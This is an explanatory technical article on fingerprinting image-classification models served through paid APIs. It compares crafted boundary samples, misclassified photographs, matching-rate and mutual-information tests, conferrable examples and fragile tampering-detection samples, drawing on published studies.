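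Using different samples helps against recurring errors, as long as the samples don't all fail together. Dietterich and Bakiri warn that a code fails when many positions are wrong at once, so they avoid similar columns. Kumoi and colleagues prove that, for their classifiers, if the noise belongs to the classes themselves and all the two-way classifiers share it, no table can reduce the extra errors to zero, however many columns it has. For boundary samples, this suggests starting from different photographs and using different pairs of labels, because seven images made from one shirt may all fail for the same reason.

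### Longer answers from the API

Top-$k$ output has so many possible forms that the lower bound allows a single query to identify one of thousands of candidates.

With a boundary sample, the longer list helps when the candidates also disagree about the lower places. If they differ only in whether "shirt" or "coat" comes first, the second label adds nothing to the first. Suppose instead that "shirt" and "coat" nearly tie for first place while "dress" and "pullover" nearly tie for third. A top-3 answer then has four possible forms, and the minimum number of queries needed to tell eight candidates apart falls from three to two. To build such a sample, the search would have to bring two pairs of labels close to a tie at once, but Schlögl and colleagues looked only for ties for first place.

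Different networks often disagree about the lower-ranked labels, even on inputs that weren't specially constructed. Maho and colleagues explain that training focuses on getting the first label right, so the labels after it are almost specific to the network. This fits their measurements on ImageNet networks, where fewer queries were needed when each answer listed more labels.

Maho and colleagues also explain why one top-1 answer is rarely enough to identify a network from a long list. A single photograph can identify any of 35 networks only if all 35 give it different labels, so at least 34 must be wrong. They conclude that such photographs must be rare, since every network is more than 70 percent accurate. Accuracy alone doesn't establish this, because it would still allow 34 of the networks to be wrong on up to about 31 percent of photographs. But the 34 wrong labels would also have to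 differ from one another, which is much less likely.

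## Do crafted samples identify models better than ordinary images?

The retailer may not need to craft a sample. Networks A and B label some ordinary photographs differently, and any of these distinguishes them as well as a boundary sample does. If the networks disagree on 5 percent of photographs, the retailer has to try 20 on average to find one, which takes 40 local queries. The gradient search in the earlier example took 380. Both methods send only one query to the paid service, so it is unclear what crafting adds.

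### Ordinary photographs and 1,081 networks

Maho and colleagues based their method on this objection. They recorded the labels that their 35 original ImageNet networks and 1,046 variants gave to 20,000 unaltered photographs. This took about 21.6 million local queries, which would cost $216 at the 0.001 cents per query assumed earlier. They then used their greedy rule to choose which photographs to send to the unknown model.

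In a closed set, detection took at most three photographs, and one was usually enough. Identification took about twice as many queries, but never more than five. Two-label boundary samples could not match this, because telling 1,081 equally likely models apart with two possible answers per query takes more than ten queries on average. An ordinary photograph can get many different labels from a thousand networks, so one answer can rule out more of them.

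The photographs were much more useful when the API returned more labels. With top-1 output, only about 0.3 percent of them, or 60 of the 20,000, could decide a detection on their own. The share rose to 4.8 percent with top-3 output and 21 percent with top-5. A single query with top-5 output was also enough to identify 90 percent of the model families.

The average number of queries grew roughly in a straight line with the number of models. If $N$ is the total number of models on the list and $k$ the number of labels in each answer, Maho and colleagues found that the average was close to:

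$$0.002\,\frac{N}{k} + \beta(k)$$

$\beta(k)$ is a constant for each answer length $k$. With top-1 output, 500 more models add about one query, whereas testing the candidates one after another would add at least 250. The formula describes the measured lists and should not be applied to much longer ones. For example, going from 1,000 models to 2,000 would add two queries by the formula, but samples that halve the list would need only one more.

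A few pairs of models gave the same answer to every photograph. Both models in each pair were variants of the same original network, so the tester could still identify that network but not the exact variant. For five of the 35 networks, for example, no photograph distinguished the original from some copies with a pruned last layer.

For a retailer choosing between published ImageNet networks, boundary samples could improve little on these results. Maho and colleagues used no crafted inputs in their identification tests, so the results don't show that photographs beat boundary samples at this task.

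### The comparison with near-boundary inputs

Maho and colleagues directly compared crafted inputs with ordinary images for open-set detection, in which the tester suspects that the service is running an altered copy of a known network, possibly one the tester has never seen. They crafted the inputs with the method of Cao and colleagues, which places inputs just past the original network's boundary. For each method, they set the threshold so that 5 percent of unrelated models would trigger a false alarm, then measured the share of true copies detected.

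| Inputs | 100 queries | 200 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Crafted near the boundary | 66.9% | 72.7% |
| Photographs chosen at random | 79.4% | 91.5% |
| Photographs, 70% of them misclassified by the original | 91.1% | 97.4% |
| Photographs on which known networks disagree most | 95.2% | 97.6% |

Even random photographs did better than the crafted inputs, but Maho and colleagues, who invented the photograph method, tested both methods themselves. They also crafted the inputs with a different algorithm. Cao and colleagues had used their own search and the Carlini-Wagner attack, whereas Maho and colleagues used Boundary Projection, a faster attack that they limited to 50 iterations and described as performing similarly. This change could partly explain the crafted inputs' weaker result.

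The gap between the averages also depends on the mix of alterations tested, because results varied widely from one alteration to another. With 100 queries, both the crafted inputs and the best photographs detected every copy stored in 16-bit numbers and every copy with a pruned last layer. When the service compressed images as JPEG files, the crafted inputs detected all the copies and the best photographs detected 98.8 percent. But the crafted inputs detected only 9.2 percent of the copies that reduced the number of colours in each image, against 99.4 percent for the photographs, and 0.5 percent of the copies in which every layer had been fine-tuned, against 94.1 percent.

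Maho and colleagues also compared photographs with sensitive samples, a fragile fingerprint from 2019. A sensitive sample is an input built so that almost any change to the network's weights will change its label. The test was meant to accept the served model only if it was the exact original, and to reject any altered copy. With 20 sensitive samples per network and the tighter of two limits on pixel changes, it wrongly accepted every 16-bit copy and every copy that compressed its input. Under the looser limit, it still accepted 97.1 percent of each. With just two photographs, it rejected every variant except 16.9 percent of those with a pruned last layer.

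This second comparison was also unfair, for a different reason. The photographs came from a table that already listed the labels given by the copies in the test, so the tester could look up which photograph exposed which copy. A sensitive sample is made from the original alone. A boundary sample is made from both candidates, as the table is, so it suits this closed-set task better than a sensitive sample does.

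### Photographs that the model gets wrong

Two years later, *Queries, Representation & Detection* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) made a larger comparison and reached a more moderate result. It tested several published fingerprints against a very simple one. The tester sends the suspect a photograph that the original network misclassifies, and reports a copy if the suspect gives the same wrong label. The paper calls this the Anna Karenina Heuristic, after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike while each unhappy one is unhappy in its own way. Similarly, accurate networks agree when they are right but tend to make different mistakes.

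The advantage over random photographs can be calculated. Suppose networks A and B have accuracies $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ and disagree on a share $\delta$ of all photographs. Among the photographs that A gets wrong, the share on which B gives a different label is at least:

$$\frac{\delta - (1-\alpha')}{1-\alpha}$$

If both networks are 80 percent accurate and disagree on 30 percent of photographs, this ratio is 0.10/0.20, or one half. A random photograph would separate them only 30 percent of the time.

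Godinot and colleagues used two existing collections of original networks, copies and unrelated networks. The next table gives the share of copies detected with 100 queries at a 5 percent false-alarm rate. The last three rows cover model extraction, in which someone trains a new network on the original's outputs.

| How the copy was made | Crafted near the boundary | Random photographs | Misclassified photographs |
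|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quantised | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Adapted to another dataset | 100% | 48% | 100% |
| Pruned | 94% | 71% | 91% |
| Extracted from probabilities | 64% | 46% | 78% |
| Extracted from labels | 12% | 7% | 46% |
| Extracted from labels, adversarial version | 2% | 6% | 92% |

In the first five rows, which are closest to the retailer's problem, crafted inputs and misclassified photographs score within three points of each other. Random photographs are clearly worse for two kinds of copy. Misclassified photographs have a large advantage only with extracted models, where the suspect is a newly trained imitation.

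The two studies' results for crafted inputs conflict. Cao and colleagues' method detected every fine-tuned copy in the later study, but almost none in the earlier one when every layer was fine-tuned. The later study used the small images of CIFAR-10 and the earlier one used ImageNet, so the method may be much weaker on large images. The implementations also differed, and neither team included the method's inventors. The studies are also not fully independent, because Erwan Le Merrer was an author of both.

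Ties at 100 percent are weak evidence. Godinot and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks are too easy, since almost any fingerprint solves most of the tasks. In one collection, the copies behaved so differently from the unrelated networks that methods based on misclassified images looked especially good. Sending more queries did not separate the methods either. Most stopped improving after 50 to 100 queries, and some that compare a model's answers to different images with one another got worse between 100 and 400.

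Testers can also combine crafting samples with choosing photographs. When Godinot and colleagues started Cao and colleagues' search from misclassified photographs instead of the usual ones, detection on one of the collections rose by about 10 percentage points. Testers who already craft samples can do the same with almost no extra work if they know the correct labels for the starting photographs.

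### Newer ways of crafting

Four researchers have since presented two crafting methods that they say outperform earlier ones. *IrisFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) places each input near the point where all the network's decision boundaries meet, instead of beside a single boundary. With ten classes, the search might aim for a probability of 0.4 for the chosen label and 0.067 for each of the other nine, which leaves a confidence gap of 0.33. An input beside a single boundary with the same top probability might have a second label at 0.39, a gap of only 0.01. The researchers expect the larger gap to keep the label from changing when someone alters the network, although the gap is an unreliable guide to the input's distance from a boundary.

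They then make several slightly different versions of each input, each with its own target label, and test every group of versions on a set of altered copies and a set of independently trained networks. They keep the groups whose matching rates differ most between the two sets, relative to the spread within each set.

The other method addresses how far past the boundary an input should go. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*, find the smallest change $\delta^*$ that alters a photograph's label and multiply it by a stretch factor $t$, which has to satisfy:

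$$1 + \frac{2\epsilon}{c\,\|\delta^*\|} < t < \frac{m}{2L\,\|\delta^*\|}$$

On the left, $\epsilon$ is the most that altering the network shifts any logit, and $c$ is the length of the gradient at the boundary. On the right, $m$ is the smallest lead that independent networks give the photograph's correct label, and $L$ is the fastest rate at which their logits change. Suppose the smallest change has length 0.5, $c$ and $L$ are both 4, $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and $m$ is 6. The factor must then lie between 1.2 and 1.5. If $\epsilon$ were 0.6 instead, the lower limit would be 1.6 and no factor would work, so the tester would discard that photograph. In practice, the researchers estimate these quantities from a limited set of models and relax the limits, so the inequality no longer guarantees the result.

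Yang and colleagues and Geng and colleagues both claim improvements, but neither claim shows whether crafted samples identify models better than ordinary photographs. Yang and colleagues claim an advantage over other methods based on adversarial examples. Geng and colleagues describe the Anna Karenina baseline as crafting adversarial examples from misclassified images, but the original baseline sends those images unaltered. Their method also combines crafting with a filter that uses other models' answers, much as Maho and colleagues picked the photographs on which known networks disagree most. A fair test would apply Geng and colleagues' filter to a large collection of ordinary photographs as well.

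Crafted images can identify networks with few queries even when the tester does not have the served model's exact weights. In *Stealing the Invisible*, Shukla, Alam and colleagues (2024) combined adversarial examples with response times to identify which of 27 pre-trained image networks a service was built on. They report 88.8 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with fewer than 20 queries, compared with 3.7 percent for random guessing. Because the timing contributed to that accuracy, the result does not show how well the images would work alone. It also cannot be compared fairly with Maho and colleagues' closed-set result, where five photographs sufficed, because their tester had an exact copy of the served model.

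### When ordinary photographs run out

Photographs work well on ImageNet partly because ImageNet networks make many mistakes. If two networks give a photograph different labels, at least one of them is wrong. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be their error rates on a set of test images. The share on which they disagree cannot be larger than the two error rates combined:

$$P(\text{disagree}) \le e_1 + e_2$$

In the proof of their formula, Godinot and colleagues split disagreements according to which network is wrong. Two networks can disagree only on images that at least one of them gets wrong, so their disagreement rate cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. For networks with error rates of 15 and 30 percent, that limit is 45 percent, which hardly restricts the tester. Networks that are 99.5 and 99.4 percent accurate can disagree on at most 1.1 percent of images. They must disagree on at least 0.1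 percent, the difference between their accuracies, so they disagree on between 10 and 110 images in a test set of 10,000.

The limit affects the number of local queries, not the number of paid ones. At 1.1 percent, the retailer has to try 91 photographs on average, which takes 182 local queries, fewer than the 380 assumed for crafting. Crafting takes fewer queries once the networks disagree on less than about 0.5 percent of photographs. At 0.1 percent, using photographs takes 2,000 local queries on average. Those queries cost only two cents at the assumed price, but the retailer may not have enough photographs. A collection of 1,000 has a 37 percent chance of containing none that separates the two networks.

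Misclassified photographs also help here. If these two networks disagree on 0.8 percent of images, at most 0.6 percentage points of that can come from images that the first network gets right and the second gets wrong. At least 0.2 points must then come from images that the first gets wrong. Those make up 0.5 percent of all images, so the second network labels at least 40 percent of them differently. Such photographs are most useful to a tester who has only one of the two networks, since a tester with both can compare their labels directly.

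High accuracy is a greater obstacle when the list of candidates is long. To split eight candidates in half, a photograph must receive one label from four of them and a different label from the other four. At most one of those labels is correct, so at least four candidates must misclassify the photograph. If each candidate has an error rate of 0.5 percent, an average of 0.04 candidates misclassify each photograph, so four or more can be wrong on no more than 1 percent of photographs. A search that aims for the middle boundary does not depend on these rare photographs.

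Maho and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot handle classifiers with almost perfect accuracy. Their open-set test needs photographs that each model gets right and others that it gets wrong, and a nearly perfect model makes too few mistakes. They expect that valuable models will still be used on tasks hard enough to produce errors. That is reasonable for ImageNet, but customers may well pay for classifiers that do easier tasks, such as reading printed digits.

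Nearly identical candidates also disagree on few ordinary images, even when they make many mistakes. Two copies of a network with 80 percent accuracy could disagree on up to 40 percent of images under the limit above, but they usually make the same mistakes. Schlögl and colleagues therefore had to build samples to tell apart processors running the same network.

The pairs of models that 20,000 photographs did not separate are another example. If two models agree on a random sample of that size, this suggests, with 95 percent confidence, that they disagree on fewer than 0.015 percent of such photographs. They may still disagree on other inputs. Tests using sensitive samples, which are made from the original model alone, accepted between 21 and 32 percent of the copies with a pruned last layer, so they did no better than photographs. Maho and colleagues did not try samples built from both models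 in a pair.

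## Does the fingerprint hold when the served model has been altered or is not on the list?

Elimination works only if the served model is one of the candidates and gives exactly the labels that the retailer recorded. But the provider may have pruned or quantised model A, or may be running a network the retailer has never seen. The retailer therefore needs a test that can still match a copy of A after a few labels have changed, and that can end without naming a candidate.

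### How elimination goes wrong

Elimination permanently rules out a model after one wrong label, so it rules out A if the service runs a pruned copy of A and pruning has changed the label on even one sample.

An unlisted model causes the opposite error, a false match. Three samples that each halve the candidate list always lead to one of the eight candidates, whatever model the service is running. The seven-sample table that corrects one error is not much safer. Seven two-label answers can form 128 sequences, and 64 of them differ from some candidate's row in at most one position. An unlisted network that returned the two labels at random would therefore pass as a candidate half the time.

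One-versus-rest samples are the weaker choice for correcting errors in a closed set, but they can help detect an unlisted network. Such a network will probably give most samples the label that most candidates give them, and if it does so on all eight, it matches no candidate. It may still return one of the unusual labels by chance. In the experiment by Cao and colleagues, separately trained networks of the same design shared the original's label on up to 9 percent of near-boundary inputs. At that rate, an unlisted network has a 37 percent chance of returning exactly one of the eight unusual labels and so being mistaken for a candidate. The retailer therefore needs many samples for each candidate and a rule for how many must match.

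### The matching-rate test

Cao and colleagues send their 100 near-boundary inputs to the suspect service and report a copy when the matching rate reaches a threshold. The threshold has to be low enough to accept altered copies and high enough to reject unrelated models.

To measure the gap between the two groups, the researchers tested three original networks. For each CIFAR dataset, the unrelated models were 50 networks of the same design as the original, 20 networks of other designs and ten random forests, which combine many decision trees. For ImageNet, the unrelated models were ten published networks.

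| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | ResNet20 | WRN-22-4 | ResNet50 |
| Altered copies | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Unrelated models | 80 | 80 | 10 |
| Lowest matching rate of a copy | 71% | 99% | 90% |
| Highest matching rate of an unrelated model | 9% | 2% | 1% |

On CIFAR-10, any matching-rate threshold from 10 to 71 percent classifies all 95 suspects correctly. Most copies matched at rates well above 71 percent. Fine-tuned and retrained copies matched on at least 99 of the 100 inputs, and copies that had lost up to half of their individual weights matched on all of them. Filter pruning, which removes whole image filters from each layer, moved the boundaries more. The matching rate on CIFAR-10 was still 100 percent with three-sixteenths of the filters removed, but it fell to 94 percent with five-sixteenths removed, 85 percent with six-sixteenths and 71 percent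 with seven-sixteenths. The copy missing seven-sixteenths of its filters was 88 percent accurate, compared with 91 percent for the original.

Cao and colleagues also wanted a score that did not depend on one choice of threshold. For a threshold $\tau$, let $R(\tau)$ be the share of copies that the test accepts (robustness) and $U(\tau)$ the share of unrelated models that it rejects (uniqueness). Their score is the area under the lower of the two curves:

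$$\text{ARUC} = \int_0^1 \min\{R(\tau),\, U(\tau)\}\, d\tau$$

A more common measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen copy has a higher matching rate than a randomly chosen unrelated model. It equals 1 if every copy has a higher matching rate than every unrelated model, however small the difference. The ARUC is also higher when the gap is wider, which matters because a tester will encounter copies and unrelated models that were not in the experiment. The near-boundary inputs had ARUCs of 0.94 on CIFAR-10, 1.00 on CIFAR-100 and 0.98 on ImageNet. The fast gradient sign method and its iterative version stayed below 0.7 on all three.

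The score depends on $k$, the margin by which the new label must lead. As $k$ rises from a low value, matching rates increase faster for copies than for unrelated models, so the score improves. Beyond some point the gap between these rates narrows and the score falls, although on ImageNet it had not begun to fall at $k = 200$. The best results came from starting with a training image and targeting the label to which the network gave the lowest probability.

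Using 10,000 inputs instead of 100 made almost no difference, and far fewer than 100 may be enough. A tester could send ten inputs and require at least five matches. If each input behaves independently, an unrelated model that matches on 9 percent of inputs would pass 0.1 percent of the time, and the most heavily pruned copy, which matches on 71 percent, would fail 4 percent of the time.

These results support the test for the alterations Cao and colleagues tried, but they only loosely bound its false-alarm rate. If none of 80 randomly chosen unrelated models passes, the tester can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 3.7 percent of such models would. With ten models, as on ImageNet, the limit is 26 percent. Xu, Wang and colleagues argue that fingerprints made of isolated points are too sensitive to shifts in the boundary and can match unrelated models that happen to resemble the original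 at those points. Their alternative, ADV-TRA, uses connected sequences of adversarial examples.

### Comparing where two networks go wrong

Maho and colleagues replace the matching rate with a distance based on mutual information, which measures how much one list of answers reveals about another. When the service returns one label per photograph, they record only whether each label is correct, do the same for the candidate, and check whether the two networks tend to be right and wrong on the same photographs.

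Suppose the retailer sends 100 photographs, of which A labels 30 correctly and 70 incorrectly, and counts the results as follows.

| | Service right | Service wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 27 | 3 |
| A wrong | 7 | 63 |

Let $p(a,s)$ be the share of photographs in each cell, and $p(a)$ and $p(s)$ the shares in each row and column. The mutual information is:

$$I = \sum_{a,s} p(a,s)\,\log\frac{p(a,s)}{p(a)\,p(s)}$$

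The entropy $H = -\sum p \log p$ measures how unpredictable each network's list is on its own. Dividing the mutual information by the smaller entropy gives a number from 0 to 1, and subtracting it from 1 gives the distance:

$$D = 1 - \frac{I}{\min(H_A, H_S)}$$

In the example, $I$ is 0.316 and the entropies are 0.611 for A and 0.641 for the service, so $D$ is 0.48. If the service were still right on 34 percent of photographs, but independently of A, the two networks would agree on about 56 percent of all photographs by chance. $D$ would then be 1, because it does not count chance agreement.

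The retailer can test unrelated networks to set a threshold for $D$ that keeps false alarms below a chosen rate, but it can't control missed copies this way. Maho and colleagues show that there is no useful theoretical limit on the distance between a copy and its original, even when both are accurate, so the retailer has to measure how many copies the test misses.

Detection also depends on the choice of reference model. When the researchers compared the service with the copy farthest from the original, instead of with the original, detection with 100 photographs fell from 91.1 to 28.4 percent. The original lies near the middle of its family, but two copies altered in different ways may be far from each other.

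### Declining to name a model

To identify a model, the tester finds the nearest candidate but names it only if the distance is below the threshold, and otherwise abstains. Maho and colleagues tested this with 30 original networks as candidates and copies of five others as unlisted models, and repeated the experiment 20 times with a different five. They set the threshold so that the tester would mistake an unlisted model for a candidate at most 5 percent of the time.

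| Photographs sent | Correct without a threshold | Correct with a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92.8% | 81.3% |
| 500 | 98.2% | 91.8% |

Both columns describe copies whose original is on the list. Without a threshold, the test assigns every unlisted model to a listed family, so the higher rates are relevant only when the tester is sure the right family is on the list. With a threshold and at least 300 photographs, the test named no wrong family for these copies, but it abstained on about 10 percent of them.

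Identification was less successful when the service returned more than one label, the opposite of the closed-set result. With 100 photographs and a threshold, the success rate was 81.3 percent for one label, 37.6 percent for three and 48.0 percent for five. When there are several labels, Maho and colleagues record the position of the correct one, so a comparison has 16 cells for three labels and 36 for five, instead of four for one. A hundred photographs are too few to estimate the share in each cell reliably.

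The test is less accurate at identifying the kind of alteration. After finding the right family, it had to distinguish six kinds: three forms of pruning, JPEG compression, a reduction in the number of colours, and randomised smoothing, which adds noise to several versions of the image and combines the answers. It was right 70.9 percent of the time with 100 photographs and 73.7 percent with 500, compared with 16.7 percent for guessing. Using two reference copies for each kind instead of one raised these rates to 76.1 and 82.5 percent. Mild alterations caused most of the errors because they leave every copy close to the original and therefore to the others.

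### Networks trained on another network's answers

A provider could also use model extraction to train an imitation of A that shares none of A's weights and only roughly follows its boundaries. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019) found in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* that the inputs of Cao and colleagues barely distinguish these imitations from independently trained networks. On CIFAR-10, imitations gave the same label as the original on 17.6 percent of the inputs, and independent networks did so on 16.3 percent. The AUC for telling the two groups apart was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance.

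Lukas and colleagues look for adversarial examples that they call conferrable, which fool the original and its imitations in the same way but do not fool independent networks. Let $T_S(x)$ be the share of imitations that give input $x$ the intended wrong label, and $T_R(x)$ the share of independent networks that do. The score is:

$$\text{Confer}(x) = T_S(x)\,\big(1 - T_R(x)\big)$$

To estimate the score, they train 18 imitations on the original's labels and 18 independent networks on the true labels. They combine the 36 networks into one model whose output approximates the score, then use gradients to alter an image until that output is high. They keep only inputs that score at least 0.95. An input therefore has to fool every imitation and no independent network, because a single exception in either group lowers the score to 17/18, or 0.944.

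The inputs worked less well on networks that had not been used to build them. Under the tightest limit on pixel changes, new imitations returned the intended label 85 percent of the time and new independent networks 42 percent. Under the loosest limit, the rates were 98 and 75 percent. Independent networks match so often partly because many of the inputs lie between similar classes, such as cats and dogs, which any network may confuse. The threshold therefore has to be high, from 63 percent under the tightest limit to 87 percent under the loosest. The ranking of retrained networks still had a perfect AUC of 1.0. The comparison with Cao and colleagues' inputs relies on Lukas and colleagues' reimplementation, in which independent networks matched more often than in the original study.

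The conferrable inputs also still worked after fine-tuning and after the removal of up to 80 percent of the weights. They failed when the imitator used adversarial training, which cut the matching rate to 15 percent, below the 75 percent threshold. They also failed when the imitator started with a network pretrained on other images and trained it further on CIFAR-10 images labelled by the original model.

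Whether this robustness helps the retailer depends on what the retailer wants to know. A test that accepts imitations can show that the service derives from A, but not that it is A itself, which is what the retailer paid for. An imitation may be smaller and cheaper to run.

### When the service uses different labels

None of these tests works directly if the provider has changed the set of labels. This happens in transfer learning, where a developer keeps the early layers of a published network (the teacher) and trains new final layers for another task. A service that sorts clothing into "summer" and "winter" never returns "shirt" or "coat", so its answers cannot match A's.

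*Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (2021) presents a way to identify the teacher from single labels. For each candidate teacher, the tester takes a real image and builds a synthetic one that produces almost the same internal values, called features, in the teacher's early layers. If the service uses those layers, its new final layers receive nearly identical features from both images and should return the same label for both, whatever labels the service uses. With a different teacher, the features differ and the labels often do too. The tester sends the service pairs built for each candidate and looks for the candidate whose pairs most often receive matching labels.

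Pairs are more likely to agree by chance when the service has fewer labels. If a service uses five labels equally often and the tester sends 20 pairs made for the wrong teacher, the probability that at least half agree by chance is only 0.3 percent. With two labels, it is 59 percent, so the tester has to require a much higher rate of agreement. The method also relies on the early layers staying close to the teacher's. If the developer fine-tunes them heavily, the paired images may no longer produce similar features.

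### Samples meant to fail

A robust fingerprint accepts a quantised copy of A as A, which is a drawback if the retailer paid for the full version. Fragile fingerprints, such as the sensitive samples from 2019, are meant to reject that copy.

Bai, He and colleagues (2024), in *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, place each sample where the boundaries of several labels meet. Starting from an ordinary image, they choose a group $G$ of $K$ labels and make small changes to increase:

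$$-\sum_{i \in G} p_i \log p_i$$

For three or more labels, this sum is largest when all $K$ have the same probability and the remaining labels have none, which places the sample at a $K$-way tie. More labels help because, if a slight alteration shifts the tied scores at random, the label that was just ahead stays ahead about one time in $K$. The answer would therefore change about half the time with two labels and about 90 percent of the time with ten.

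One test for tampering needs only one label per query and reports tampering if any answer differs from the original model's. On CIFAR-10, researchers relabelled one training image and fine-tuned the last layer to learn the new label. A single sample detected the change 35.7 percent of the time with $K = 2$ and 65.2 percent with $K = 10$. If samples fail independently, five samples with $K = 10$ would detect it 99.5 percent of the time. In the experiments, five samples with a large enough $K$ caught every altered model across six kinds of tampering and three image datasets.

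A dishonest provider might try to preserve the labels on any test samples it knows. Bai and colleagues gave such a provider 1,000 of their samples in an experiment and trained the altered network until it passed all of them. Detection with other samples fell by only about 10 percent, and they credit the variety of starting images for keeping the drop small.

Another route to sensitivity is to find inputs whose scores depend strongly on the weights. If $u$ is the leading label, $v$ the runner-up and $\Delta W$ a small change to the weights, the lead of $u$ changes by approximately:

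$$\nabla_W\,(z_u - z_v) \cdot \Delta W$$

Altering a model changes a sample's label when the resulting change in scores outweighs the top class's original lead. Samples near a tie have only a small lead to overcome, while the older sensitive samples are chosen for their large gradients. *SDBF* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches by placing samples near steep parts of the boundary, where the scores change quickly, and spreading them over different parts of it. Because calculating every sample's gradient would be slow, the method uses the size and spread of the logits instead.

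On ImageNet, a single steep-boundary sample with $K = 10$ detected very light fine-tuning of the last layer 91.4 percent of the time, compared with 88.7 percent for the 2024 method and 35.4 percent for sensitive samples. It detected quantisation 94.7 percent of the time and a different architecture 96.1 percent of the time. It improved on the 2024 method at the same $K$ by only 0.3 to 4.7 percentage points, so most of the sensitivity comes from the many-way tie.

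The robust inputs of Geng and colleagues lie in the same general region, but one label is still clearly more probable than the others. Bai and colleagues aim for inputs that give ten labels a probability of 10 percent each, so almost any change can alter which label is most probable.

### Family first, exact version second

No single sample can both help to recognise an altered copy of A and reveal that alteration. A sample whose label changes when A is quantised reveals the quantisation but counts against recognising the copy as A, while one whose label stays the same helps to recognise the copy but cannot reveal the quantisation. A fingerprint can still contain both kinds of sample. *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Models* (2025) combines samples from the stable interior of a class with samples near the boundary, though it does so to make ownership tests more robust.

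The retailer can use robust inputs to find the model's family and fragile ones to check its version. It might first send 160 photographs, since Maho and colleagues detected 95 percent of altered copies with that number, at a 5 percent false-alarm rate. If the answers point to A, it could then send five inputs constructed so that the exact version it paid for gives many classes equal scores.

| Family test | Version test | Conclusion |
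|---|---|---|
| Matches A | All five labels match | No sign that the model differs from A |
| Matches A | At least one label differs | Probably an altered copy of A, unless something else changed the label |
| Matches another candidate | Not needed | Probably a version of that candidate |
| Matches nobody | Not needed | An unlisted model, or a copy altered too much to recognise |

This plan combines published methods that their inventors tested separately, so its overall error rate is unknown. The version test is more fragile, because an input near a decision boundary may also change label when an honest provider runs A on another processor or resizes the image.

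If the retailer expects to find A, it can save queries by sending the fragile samples before the photographs. An unrelated network is unlikely to return A's label on five many-way ties, so five matches support both the family and the version, and the retailer can stop. After a mismatch, it needs the photographs to find out whether the service runs an altered A or something else. If there is a 79 percent chance that the provider is honest and the fragile samples give no wrong results, this order takes about 39 queries on average instead of more than 160. For a long list of equally likely candidates, the family test should still come first, because each candidate would need its own set of fragile samples.

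## What between the query and the label can spoil the answer?

Even if the provider runs model A with exactly the weights the retailer tested, the service can return a different label from the one the retailer recorded. The retailer builds a sample as a list of 32-bit numbers, then saves it as an image file, which rounds them. The service decodes the file, resizes the picture and runs the network on its own hardware, perhaps together with other customers' pictures. Each step slightly changes the network's input or its scores, which can be enough to change the label of a sample close to a boundary.

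### Rounding in the image file

An ordinary image file stores each pixel value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. The samples that Schlögl and colleagues built often differ from the original image by less than one of these grey levels. They measured the difference with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the largest possible pixel value with the root-mean-square (RMS) change:

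$$\text{PSNR} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{255}{\text{RMS}}$$

The RMS change is the square root of the average squared change per pixel. Each 20-decibel (dB) increase in PSNR divides the RMS change by 10. At 70 dB, the RMS change is $255/10^{3.5}$, or about 0.08 grey levels.

Schlögl and colleagues could assemble sets of their least distorted samples that identify all four processor groups. No sample in these sets is below 70.93 dB on Fashion-MNIST or 77.05 dB on CIFAR-10.

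| Sample | PSNR | RMS change in grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| Most distorted, Fashion-MNIST | 38.71 dB | 2.96 |
| Median, Fashion-MNIST | 50.10 dB | 0.80 |
| Worst in the best identifying set, Fashion-MNIST | 70.93 dB | 0.07 |
| Worst in the best identifying set, CIFAR-10 | 77.05 dB | 0.04 |

The original photograph has whole-number pixel values, so rounding restores any pixel that the search moved by less than half a level. At 70 dB, the average squared change is 0.0065. A pixel that moved by half a level has a squared change of 0.25, so at most 2.6 percent of pixels can have moved that far, or 20 of the 784 in a Fashion-MNIST picture. Rounding restores all the others, leaving the original photograph or something very close to it, which all the processors will almost certainly label the same way.

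Samples altered more visibly keep some of their alteration, but rounding still shifts each pixel by up to half a level. If the errors are spread evenly over that range, their RMS size is 0.29 levels, more than three times that of the entire alteration at 70 dB. Whether the label changes depends on how far the errors move the image towards the boundary. If they are unrelated to the gradient, this distance is typically also 0.29 levels, or 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1, however many pixels the image has.

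If a processor sample has a confidence gap of $10^{-6}$, its top two logits differ by about $2 \times 10^{-6}$. If the gradient of that difference has length 10, the boundary is about $2 \times 10^{-7}$ away, and rounding typically moves the image more than 5,000 times as far. A sample for two different networks may be much farther from the boundaries. If both boundaries are 0.01 away, the typical rounding error covers only about a ninth of that distance.

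Schlögl and colleagues did not solve the problem of making samples survive rounding to 8 bits, which they noted conflicts with a high PSNR. Möller and colleagues did find such samples, as 8-bit images, for pairs of software libraries. For networks A and B, the retailer can save the sample, reopen the file and check both labels again, which takes two local queries.

### Resizing, cropping and compression

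Most services also fit the picture to the network's input size. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, used a common procedure for ImageNet networks. It resizes the picture to 256 pixels, cuts out the central 224 by 224 and scales the values to between 0 and 1. If the retailer builds a 224 by 224 pixel sample and the service applies this procedure, the network receives only the central 196 by 196 pixels, enlarged, and almost a quarter of the sample is lost.

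Resizing also mixes neighbouring pixels. If a service halves a picture's width and height by averaging blocks of four pixels, raising two pixels in a block by one level and lowering the other two by one level leaves the average unchanged, so the alteration disappears. JPEG compression has a similar effect because it stores fine detail less precisely than broad areas of light and dark.

Samples with enough room can survive this, as Cao and colleagues' near-boundary inputs did in the JPEG tests by Maho and colleagues.

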